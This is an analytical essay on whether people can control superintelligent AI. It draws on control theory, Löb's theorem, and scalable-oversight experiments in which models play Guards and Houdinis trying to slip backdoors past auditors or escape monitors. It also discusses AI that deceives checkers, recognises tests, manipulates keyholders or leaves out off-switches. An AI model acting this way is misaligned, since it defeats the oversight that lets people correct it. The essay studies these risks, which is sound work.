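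Yampolskiy also rejects the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to build AI that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Yampolskiy argues that people aren't safely in control of a machine that doesn't know how it should do its job. However, uncertainty can make a machine easier to control, just as a new assistant who isn't sure which files to throw away will ask first instead of throwing out the wrong ones. Yampolskiy's worry that people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they want is stronger, since people are often inconsistent. Russell himself notes that people's actions don't always match their aims, as when someone loses a chess game without meaning to.

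Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the results by obstacle: limits on what people can deduce, learn from limited data, or practically compute; systems that look alike from outside; and conflicting goals. Most of the general mathematical theorems are proven, but several claims about advanced AI are not. For instance, the survey lists as unproven the claim that nobody can interrupt an intelligent agent. According to the survey, researchers have shown that interruption is possible under some assumptions and impossible under others.

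They also present their own result about explanations, but only sketch the proof. A complete record of an AI's computation would be too long for a person to follow, so any useful explanation has to leave things out. Several simplified explanations may then fit the same decision, and a dishonest AI can choose one that sounds innocent. Suppose a program rejects loan applicants because of where they live, but all the applicants it has rejected also have low savings. It can give low savings as the reason, and its past decisions won't contradict that explanation. A checker can investigate further by submitting an application from the same area with large savings, though this helps only if the program doesn't recognise the test.

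Brcic and Yampolskiy write that probabilistic guarantees are attainable even though perfect ones are not, and that the question is how much is enough.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy argues that researchers should show the control problem is solvable before they put resources into solving it. He calls this standard practice in computer science and places the burden of proof on those who claim that control is possible. In his view, their arguments so far are mostly personal opinions.

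Some of the people Yampolskiy quotes give reasons for thinking that control may be possible. Tobias Baumann, who put the chance of aligning AI with its operators' goals at about 80% after considering other people's views, argues that designers can choose an AI's internal structure and goals, which an employer can't do with an employee. He adds that only one approach has to work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that clearly stated algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable or provably impossible within ten years, so early failures are weak evidence of impossibility. These arguments don't prove that control is possible, but research can be worthwhile without that proof.

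Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's warning against declaring the problem impossible too soon. The claim that nobody can build a safe AI covers every possible design, including ones nobody has thought of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky compares the claim to saying that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine. He says "impossible" can mean either that someone has proved from stated assumptions that a thing can't be done, or that the speaker can't see any way to do it. Yudkowsky says he has always used the word in the second sense, while Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first.

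Yudkowsky also says that such a proof would have to show either that an AI can't modify itself many times and keep its aims stable with a known, low total probability of failure, or that nobody can tie those aims to the intended results with a similarly low probability of failure. Either result would rule out control with a low risk of failure, as well as guaranteed control. Yampolskiy quotes this passage, but the "Disobey!" paradox proves neither claim, because it doesn't set a lower limit on the probability of failure. He has therefore proved that perfect obedience is impossible, but his larger claim, that no controlled superintelligence can exist, is closer to Yudkowsky's second sense.

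The burden of proof also depends on what people are deciding. A company that wants to release a dangerous system should have to show that people can control it, just as an aircraft maker has to justify a new aircraft. Someone who claims that control is impossible has to justify that too, and the lack of a proof that control is possible isn't enough. If neither side has a proof, it may be wise not to build the system, but whether people could control it remains an open question.

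Either kind of proof needs precise terms. *The Control Problem*, an online essay about whether the problem is unsolved or unsolvable, gives an example of two easily confused claims: that an AI aims its outputs at not killing people, and that it doesn't cause everyone's death. A machine could satisfy the first and still kill everyone through a side effect nobody was monitoring.

### Haider's five limits

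In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues for a similar conclusion. Haider defines complete control as being able to predict everything an AI does and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation, and gives five reasons why this is unattainable. They include Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" paradox, the claim that no set of rules can capture all of morality, and the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can detect harm in every program.

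Haider says only the first reason concerns explicit control and the other four concern implicit control. But Haider uses "implicit control" to mean shaping an AI through its rewards and learning environment, while Yampolskiy uses it to mean an AI that interprets orders with common sense. Those four reasons therefore don't fill the gap in Yampolskiy's argument about the middle kinds of control.

The remaining two reasons concern self-modifying AI. Haider describes an AI called Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. Before building a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2.0, whose actions it can't fully predict, it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves to be good really is good. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove its own soundness, so if both versions reason within the same system,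 the first can't give such a proof for the second. People may be able to give one by accepting stronger assumptions than the successor uses, but then they have to justify those assumptions.

The other reason is the most relevant to sufficient control, because it concerns whether an AI will let people correct it. One proposed design, utility indifference, makes an AI indifferent to whether it is shut down. Haider explains, following work by Nate Soares and colleagues, that such an AI also has no reason to spend anything on keeping its off-switch working. If it builds a helper program and including an off-switch costs one cent more, it will leave the switch out. This is a serious flaw in that design, but it doesn't show that every design has a similar flaw.

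Haider's conclusion is more modest than the paper's title suggests. Haider recommends giving up on complete control and, in effect, seeking sufficient control by putting resources into monitoring, human oversight and methods with a small but non-zero error rate.

### Whether partial control is enough

Yampolskiy thinks that partial control is probably not enough in most cases, and that there is no such thing as partial safety where human existence is at stake. Extinction can't be undone, but one system that could cause it can still be far safer than another. A system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has about a 9.5% chance of doing so within a century, while a system with a one in a million chance each year has about a 0.01% chance. Yampolskiy seems to agree at the end of his article, where he writes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. Over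 a longer period the small yearly risks add up, which is closer to the argument he makes in interviews. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out one of these interviews premise by premise, and includes his comparison of permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine.

He also argues that people could in principle check every possible decision of a narrow AI, because the number is finite, while a general AI has infinitely many. However, infinitely many possibilities can sometimes be checked, as when the tiny neural network's infinitely many inputs were divided into just two cases. A general AI is vastly harder to divide up this way, but that doesn't prove that checking it is impossible.

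Yampolskiy's practical proposals all aim at partial control. He wants people to be able to undo a decision to put AI in charge. He also suggests using collections of narrow systems instead of a single general one, which might preserve much of the benefit while keeping people partly in control. SciTechDaily reports that he wants AI to be easy to modify, limit and understand, and wants people to classify every system as controllable or uncontrollable. This classification would have little purpose if no form of control worked.

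Yampolskiy has more recently applied the argument to existing systems. At the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul in September 2026, someone asked him whether people are in control of AI agents that can use computers, email and bank accounts. According to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he replied, "No, we're not." He said real control would require understanding how a system works inside and predicting its specific actions as well as its general behaviour. Control doesn't usually require this much, since a chess player who can't predict a strong program's next move can still close the program.

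In the same talk, Yampolskiy dismissed many of AI companies' safeguards as "after-the-fact filtering", because they block words or topics after a model has started producing them. But a filter that acts after the model can still prevent harm. For example, if an agent tries to transfer money, a separate program can block the payment. Filters are weaker against harms that their designers didn't foresee, and a general agent can fail in more ways than a narrow one. So he has a good reason to prefer narrow tools, such as systems that predict how proteins fold, even if agents can be controlled.

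Yampolskiy's claim that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones is the part of his case that could rule out sufficient control. He argues that a controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it controls, so people would need a second superintelligence to control the first, a third to control the second, and so on without end. He supports the claim mainly by saying that there seems to be no evidence against it. People control chess programs they could never beat, but those programs can't stop anyone from closing them, and a superintelligence might be able to.

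## Controlling a system that is faster and more complex than its controller

Yampolskiy gives little evidence for his claim that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Cybernetics and control theory have exact results about what a controller needs, but these concern how many responses it has, how those responses depend on the system's state, and how much information it receives at each step, rather than how intelligent it is.

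### Eight disturbances and two responses

Ashby first published the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (Ashby, 1991), a later reprint, applies it to the control of complex systems.

A dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, with 0 following 7. It starts at 0, and a disturbance turns it forward by 0 to 7 notches. The controller sees where the dial has stopped and can leave it there or turn it four notches further. The table shows where the dial ends up.

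| Notches the disturbance turns the dial | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller leaves it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Controller turns it four notches | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the controller leaves the dial alone after the first four disturbances and turns it after the others, the dial always ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3. No other rule gives fewer outcomes. With two responses for eight disturbances, the controller must use one of them for at least four disturbances, and those four lead to four different outcomes because the same response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. To keep the dial at 0 every time, the controller would need eight responses.

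*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version that also counts passive buffering:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses, and K the amount that buffering removes, all measured in bits. For the dial, subtracting V(R) and K from V(D) gives 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. If a catch made the dial slip back from every odd number to the even number below it, K would be one bit, and the controller could keep the dial to 0 and 2.

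The D/R limit assumes that no row of the table contains the same outcome twice, and many useful controls violate this assumption. Suppose the controller has a lever that returns the dial to 0 from any position. That one response is enough for eight disturbances or any larger number. An off-switch works the same way, because it turns the machine off regardless of what the machine was doing.

So the law doesn't rule out human control of an AI just because the AI has far more possible actions than people have responses. Ruling it out also requires showing that no response works like the lever. There may be no such response if the AI can interfere with its off-switch, or if its earlier actions continue to do damage after it stops.

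### A model in a weak sense

Roger Conant and Ashby's paper on the good regulator theorem, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", proves much less than its title suggests. The theorem doesn't show that people are unable to control an AI too complex for them to understand, though the title could be read that way.

In its setting, a regulator sees the state of a system and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

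H = −Σ p log₂ p

p is the probability of each outcome. H is zero if the same outcome always occurs and two bits if four outcomes are equally likely. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that makes H as low as possible always gives the same response to the same state.

To see why, suppose that a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be more concentrated and H would fall. The best regulator therefore never mixes outcomes within a state. If several responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random adds complexity for no benefit, so the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

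Conant and Ashby's "model" is just this rule from states to responses. For the dial without a lever, one such rule is to leave the dial alone when it reads 0 to 3 and turn it when it reads 4 to 7, which uses only one bit of information about the dial. With the lever, the controller can pull it every time without looking, and this rule still counts as a model even though it contains no information about the dial. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says that the original paper makes misleading claims and doesn't clearly state what it shows.

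Low entropy is also a poor definition of good regulation, since a heating system that keeps every room at exactly 45°C achieves it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2021) replaces low entropy with maximum expected utility, allows the regulator to have imperfect knowledge, and looks for a more sensible notion of a model.

A controller needs a richer model if it has to store information before it knows which decisions it will face. A doctor who will only have to decide whether to operate could write down "yes" or "no" and forget the rest, but a doctor who may have to treat any later complication needs to remember much more. People who supervise a general-purpose AI are more like the second doctor, though how much they need to know still depends on which outcomes they have to prevent.

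### How many bits control takes

Ashby also observed that a regulator can't regulate more than its capacity to receive and pass on information allows. The data-rate theorem makes this precise for systems whose departures grow. The simplest case is

x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t)

where x is the departure from the desired state and u is the controller's input. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in a range of width L. One step later, the range is |a|L wide. The input u can move this range but can't make it narrower. Only information about x can do that.

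If the controller receives R bits at each step, it can distinguish 2ᴿ messages, which can at best divide the range into 2ᴿ equal parts. The width after one step is then

|a|L/2ᴿ

The range shrinks only if 2ᴿ is greater than |a|, so R must be greater than log₂|a|. If it is, the controller can choose u to centre the range on zero, so x shrinks along with the range.

For a = 4, log₂|a| is 2. If the range starts one unit wide and the controller receives one bit per step, the width doubles each time and exceeds 1,000 after ten steps. With two bits the width stays at one, and with three it falls below 0.001 after ten steps. Two bits aren't enough to bring x to zero, and they can't keep it bounded if new disturbances add w to the width at every step, because the width then grows by w each time. With three bits, it settles at 2w.

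Slower growth requires less information. For a = 1.1, the minimum is about 0.14 bits per step, so one bit every seven steps is enough. For a = 0.5, the controller needs no information, because departures die out by themselves. If a linear system has several independent parts, the total is the sum of log₂|a| over the parts that grow. A system with a million parts that settle by themselves and one part with a = 4 therefore needs just over two bits per step. Complexity alone doesn't make a system hard to control in this sense, because the information required depends on how many kinds of departure grow and how fast.

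The effect of speed is more serious. Suppose a system takes 50 steps between corrections. With a = 1.1, a departure of 1 grows to about 117 in that time, and the controller needs almost seven bits per correction. With a = 4, the controller needs more than 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of text, but the departure grows to about 10³⁰ before the correction arrives. If a much smaller departure does permanent damage, putting more information in the next correction will not help.

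### The slow CEO

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene in time. He concluded that people who use such a machine had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) quotes the passage.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, argued against building superintelligence at all in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In a later essay, *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their makers. He takes meaningful human control to mean that people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

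His main example is a human CEO who runs at a fiftieth of the company's speed. A year for the company is about a week for the CEO. While the CEO sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400 hours, enough for ten 40-hour working weeks. In Clark's (2025) summary of the story in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but can't keep waiting for decisions. They develop procedures for working around the CEO and gradually take over the company's decisions so that it can run at its own speed.

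The CEO can also read only a tiny part of what the company writes, so the staff must choose what goes into the summaries. If their goals differ slightly from the CEO's, the difference can affect thousands of decisions before the CEO hears of any, even if nobody lies. Aguirre thinks human control would be impossible or meaningless even with perfect alignment, because the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought are too great. He also expects competition and the profits from delegation to discourage companies from slowing their systems down.

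The CEO could catch up if the company worked more slowly, but slowing down wouldn't help everyone who oversees something more capable than they are. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes Ajeya Cotra's example of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. The child can't tell good advice from bad, even with unlimited time. People supervising a superintelligence could lack both the time to keep up with it and the ability to judge its advice.

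Still, owners often control companies they know little about. Shareholders may vote only once a year, but they can replace the board because auditors, courts and rival managers work as fast as the company does and enforce the shareholders' rights. The CEO in Aguirre's story has no such help. The story is therefore a good argument that people would lose control of a much faster system if they left it running, but a weaker argument that no arrangement could prevent this.

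Aguirre accepts that there might be a technical route to controlled superintelligence, using formally verified systems built with extreme care, whose abilities are expanded gradually. He thinks this would require developers to reverse almost all their current priorities.

### Controlling less, with better tools and different machines

People don't need to control every variable. If the dial is harmless at 0, 1, 2 or 3, two responses are enough, even though the controller can't choose among those four values. But Chin and colleagues treat time as part of requisite variety, because a controller can have the right response and still react too late.

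The newsletter Understanding AI predicts that people will keep the high-level decisions. In its example, a military drone makes its own tactical choices while generals decide where it flies and what kinds of targets it attacks. A reader objects that this assumes a limit on AI's intelligence, since an AI may one day be better at strategy too. Generals could still keep the decision in that case, though an army that expects to lose otherwise may well give it up. The generals also need to know that the drone follows their strategy. If its tactical choices can start a war, setting the strategy won't give the generals control over whether one starts.

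Tools can supply variety that a person lacks. Someone with only two buttons, "on" and "off", can start a machine that monitors the dial and turns it back to 0 after any disturbance. The requirements still apply, but to the machine, which needs eight responses and enough information to choose among them. Similarly, someone can set a thermostat once in autumn and leave it to respond to the weather all winter.

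In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people using an AI chat assistant that sometimes made mistakes did substantially better on the study's tasks than either the assistant alone or people without it. This is encouraging, but an assistant that makes unintentional mistakes is easier to work with than one whose goal is to mislead its user.

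The data-rate theorem takes *a* as given, but a designer can often reduce it. For example, an agent could stop after every ten actions and wait for permission to continue. A slow supervisor would then delay the work without losing control of the agent. This works only if the agent can't do serious harm in ten actions and people review what they approve.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that experiments and institutions would slow even a superintelligent agent. Suppose a project takes 100 days of thinking and ten days of waiting for tests and permits. An AI that thinks 50 times faster would finish in 12 days instead of 110, which is only about nine times faster. The paper recommends gates that software can't pass by itself, such as physical keys and rules that require several people to authorise an action. It acknowledges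 that purely digital settings, such as financial transfers at machine speed, often lack such gates.

The paper accepts that an AI might manipulate people into handing over control, but argues that a decisive transfer would still have to pass through institutional and technical chokepoints. This argument is weaker where the chokepoints are people, whom the AI could also manipulate. For example, requiring a physical key slows down an AI acting without permission but does little against one that can persuade every keyholder.

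### How well weaker models supervise stronger ones

Scalable oversight is the study of how people or AI systems can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance that oversight succeeds changes with the difference in ability. Their experiments are games between a Guard, which tries to supervise, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the supervision.

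They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, p is 50%. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, p is one in 11, or about 9%. Each model received separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

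The first experiment used a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models with greater general ability played better, until they found the best strategy and could improve no further. The player who moves first can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and finally 21, so a child who has memorised these numbers and goes first will beat any superintelligence. The more intelligent player therefore does not always win, though few real tasks are so simple.

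The other four games are closer to supervision. The percentages below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
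| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so debate is less of an exception than it looks. Engels and colleagues estimated these rates from lines fitted to the results of many pairings, rather than observing them directly in matches with a gap of exactly 400 points. The estimates assume that neither side reaches a plateau, and they fall further as the gap grows.

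The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed. Suppose one point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. If the game favours Guards enough that a Guard is evenly matched with a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability, supervising that Houdini directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, each step succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With three models in between, the chance that every step succeeds is about 52%. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, supervising a Houdini 400 points stronger succeeds about 9% of the time in one step and about 6% in two.

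Nested oversight helps when supervising is easier than escaping supervision, but beyond some number of steps, adding more lowers the chance of success. The calculation assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its supervisor has successfully overseen it, and that the steps are independent. An error that passes from one model to the next would violate both assumptions.

The games are limited as evidence in other ways. The Houdinis behaved badly because their instructions told them to, so the results provide little evidence about a model that has learned to deceive for its own reasons. In Backdoor Code, smarter models were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, but no more likely to get a working one past the Guard. Many of these faults would be obvious to a person. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, but a model that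 can tell a good escape story may not be able to escape. These differences could make real supervision easier or harder than in the games.

Later research has examined more closely how to improve the supervisor. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies the tendency to favour existing beliefs as a challenge for scalable oversight. It also observes that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger system. Good supervision could therefore widen the gap between the two systems in the next round of supervision.

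*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol for supervising agents while they take a sequence of actions. It combines methods that make agents cautious with conformal methods, which use earlier cases to set a threshold that limits the error rate. Such limits usually depend on new cases being like the earlier ones, and an agent that changes its behaviour may violate that condition. The paper also describes theoretical work on whether debate stays reliable when a debater's argument is too complicated for the judge to find its flaw.

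### When the tools are AI systems too

A supervisor fast enough to oversee a superintelligence would probably have to be automated, and one that makes complex judgements would probably have to be an AI. People may then know as little about the supervisor as about the system it supervises. Any doubt about whether the supervisor works as intended limits how much protection people can claim it provides, however well it does in tests, and the same is true of inspections of a model's internal workings. A second AI supervisor adds little protection if it shares the first one's faults.

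This problem therefore most weakens the reply that AI tools can amplify a controller's variety. The reply still holds for tools that people can check without another AI. A short program can check a proof that a superintelligence found, and a counter can stop a machine after a fixed number of steps. Like the child with the memorised numbers, these tools don't have to get smarter as the other system does. But they can't decide whether a new drug is safe or a business plan is honest, and people would most want help with judgements like these.

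An AI tool might also have its own reasons to be careful about more powerful systems. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it switched on another AI whose goal was to accumulate power, the second AI would take all the resources and leave none for paperclips. Under the paper's assumptions, the first AI would therefore not switch it on, though it would still activate a research AI that it could control. This gives some reason to expect restraint from an AI that understands the danger, but its aim would be to protect its paperclip production, and it might see people as an obstacle to that as well.

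Controlling only what matters remains useful because it reduces how much anyone has to supervise. People can see for themselves whether there is food in the shops, even if AI runs every farm and lorry. But by the time the shelves are empty, it may be too late to fix the cause. People also can't detect a dangerous virus or a weakness in a bank's software just by looking, so they would still depend on instruments, and perhaps on the AI that interprets the readings.

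The reply that people can choose the machine's design holds up best, provided that they make the choice themselves and can check that the machine matches it. An agent that stops unless someone turns a key doesn't need a monitor as intelligent as itself. But if AI systems design their successors faster than people can review the plans, this reply has the same weakness as the others. People would then have to limit how quickly the designs change, as well as how quickly each machine acts.

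## Keeping control for as long as the system exists

Slower changes give people more time to review each one, but control still has to hold through every later modification, for as long as the system exists. This is called perpetual control. Remmelt Ellen, who argues that nobody can keep fully autonomous AI safe in the long run, compares designing for perpetual control with designing a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy made the same comparison in 2024. In his view, people hope for a device that makes every new version of an AI as safe as the last, even though the AI keeps learning and rewriting its own code.

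### The comparison with perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine stops because it loses energy to its surroundings. Ellen's learning machine keeps running, but its interactions with the world gradually change it until it no longer runs as intended. Engineers can add mechanisms to correct these changes, but Ellen expects the mechanisms to fail eventually, as every scheme for returning lost energy to a perpetual motion machine has failed. He asks how anyone could choose a starting state that ensures the machine always stays safe if only a tiny fraction of its possible futures are safe.

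Small losses add up, and in that one respect the comparison is apt. A flywheel that loses 0.1% of its energy on every turn has about 37% left after 1,000 turns, and a better bearing would only make it stop later.

But a perpetual motion machine has to run without outside energy, while a control system can draw power, spare parts and information from outside for as long as it runs. A refrigerator stays cold for years without breaking any law of physics, as long as it is plugged in. Conservation of energy also rules out every perpetual motion machine, whatever its design. Nobody has found a similar law under which a machine's good behaviour must deteriorate. Ellen's argument depends on such a law, and substrate-needs convergence is an attempt to provide one.

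Ellen accepts that no machine will run for ever. He treats the perpetual learning machine as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine that engineers use as a theoretical limit, and says the period that matters in practice is decades to centuries. Some claims that are true over infinite time are false over 500 years.

### How small risks add up

Let p₁ be the chance that the first version of a system escapes control for good, p₂ the chance that the second does if the first didn't, and so on. The chance that none of the first n versions fails is

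(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If every version has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that 1,000 versions all stay under control is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A system that changes once a year takes 1,000 years to go through that many versions, while one that changes every hour takes about six weeks.

Now suppose the first version has a 0.1% chance of failing and each later version has half the chance of the one before. These chances never add up to more than 0.2%, however many versions there are, so the chance that no version ever fails is about 99.8%.

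The sum of the chances is what matters in general. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance that the first n versions all stay under control is at most

exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ))

If the sum grows without limit, this falls to zero. If the sum is finite, and no single version is certain to fail, the chance of lasting control stays above zero for ever. Here is what happens with four patterns:

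| Chance of failure per version | No failure in 10 versions | No failure in 1,000 | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 99.0% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1% divided by the version's number | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves each time | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Starts at one in a million and doubles each time | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |

A falling chance of failure doesn't always prevent eventual failure. If the chance is inversely proportional to the version number, some version will eventually fail, but there is still a 98.6% chance of getting through the first million versions without a failure. That could satisfy people who care about the next few centuries. The pattern in which the chance doubles with each version looks safest for the first ten versions, but the chance of getting through the first 20 without a failure is only 27%, and the 21st is certain to fail. A good early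 record therefore doesn't show which pattern a system follows.

The chance of lasting control also depends on whether the risk recurs with each new version. Suppose a sound method of checking new versions never lets a bad one through, an unsound method fails immediately, and people are 99.9% sure that their method is sound. The chance of lasting control is then 99.9%, however many versions follow, because the doubt concerns one fixed fact. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that a new fault gets through at each check, the risk accumulates with every version.

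Testing alone can't establish that the chances keep halving. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each later version would need twice as many as the one before, so the 21st would need about three billion. A proof that covered all later versions at once would avoid this.

### Proving that a successor is safe

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite is useful. If each version could prove that the next was safe, and the proofs' assumptions about the world were true, the chance of failure would be zero at every step.

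*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies whether such a chain is possible. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to build one runs into the Löbian obstacle, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes as an agent's inability to prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true.

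Haider's Deep Thought 1.0 faces this obstacle in building Deep Thought 2.0. Both agents reason in the same formal system, T. To approve its successor, Deep Thought 1.0 would have to prove in T that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe, and it can't.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives in its standard form. If T proves "if X is provable, then X", then T proves X. This holds for every statement X, including false ones, so if T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could also prove that 0 = 1.

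The theorem is surprising, but the proof is short:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". A sentence can refer to itself in this way much as the program Contrary could take its own text as input.
2. T can show that if L is provable, then X is provable too. A proof of L gives a proof of "if L is provable, then X", and it also lets T prove that L is provable.
3. Suppose T also proves "if X is provable, then X". Combined with step 2, this gives "if L is provable, then X".
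4. That is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. T can therefore also prove that L is provable.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves X.

So A's failure to prove B safe is no evidence that B is dangerous. A mathematician may have excellent reasons to trust T, but A can't turn those reasons into a proof within T.

One way round this is to give A a stronger system, consisting of T plus the assumption that T is sound. A can then approve B, which uses plain T. But B can approve only a successor that uses a system weaker than T. A line of agents that starts with 100 such assumptions, each covering the soundness of T and all the assumptions below it, uses them up after 100 generations. Each agent has to reason with a weaker logic than its parent, even though it is meant to be more capable.

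*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests forbidding B to act and using it only to find proofs. If B gives A a proof that a particular action is safe, A can check every line and doesn't have to trust B's reasoning in general. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. It might be free to improve its planning, for example, but not to change the checker that approves its plans. The drawback is that the checker's logic can't improve, and something has to protect the checker from the rest of the machine.

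Other researchers change how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) sets out a logic of belief and knowledge in which Löb's theorem is not derivable. Its agents are confident in particular beliefs they have good reasons for, but have no general confidence in their beliefs. This removes the contradiction, though such an agent still needs some reason to trust a successor whose conclusions it hasn't checked.

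Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities escape the obstacle, but he didn't show that they would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. But when agents accept less than certainty, the risks can again add up over many modifications. An agent that needs a 99% chance of getting through a billion modifications can allow each one only about a one in 100 billion chance of going wrong, unless its doubts are all about the same few facts.

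*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies systems that must verify a modification before adopting it. Rice's theorem is usually applied to single programs, but this paper considers how a proposed modification relates to the agent that would adopt it. It constructs programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. Such self-reference rules out a checker that judges every possible modification correctly, but not one that rejects every modification it can't verify.

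The Löbian obstacle thus limits one kind of guarantee, in which an agent proves in its own formal system that all its successors will reason correctly. Even a successful proof would cover only what it describes, so a proof about code wouldn't cover the chips, cables and power stations that the code depends on.

### Substrate-needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry developed an argument about those physical parts. Ellen, who regards him as a mentor, has written many of its public explanations. *Substrate Needs Convergence* states the conclusion in its strongest form, that a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle, so the only way to be safe is not to build such an ecosystem. "Substrate" here means the physical material a system is made of.

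Will Petillo sets the argument out in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without saying whether he thinks it is true. In a shorter form:

1. A fully autonomous AI has to keep replacing and changing its own parts.
2. Its control loops can track only a small share of the effects those parts have on the world.
3. Selection favours whatever effects help the parts to persist and multiply.
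4. No control system can hold back this selection indefinitely.
5. Machine parts need conditions that people can't survive.

The machinery would therefore eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if its makers had given it good goals. This differs from the more familiar worry that an AI will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. This outcome requires no planning, just as dinosaurs did not plan to grow feathers for flight.

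All hardware wears out, so an AI that maintains itself must run the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines that make replacement parts. Ellen and Petillo therefore treat such an AI as a changing population of parts rather than a single agent. An economy that had automated all its production would count as such an AI, even if it contained many separate AI systems. No such economy exists, and the argument is not about today's language models, because people make and repair their hardware.

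### Effects that control loops can't track

Each step of a control loop leaves something out. Ellen observes that a machine's control signals are a tiny part of the physical signals it exchanges with its surroundings, and that errors at one step carry over to the next.

Petillo asks whether the world is more like a gas or like three bodies orbiting one another. A gas's pressure is predictable because the random movements of its molecules average out. With three orbiting bodies, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a billion exceeds the measured quantity itself after 30 steps, and measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps.

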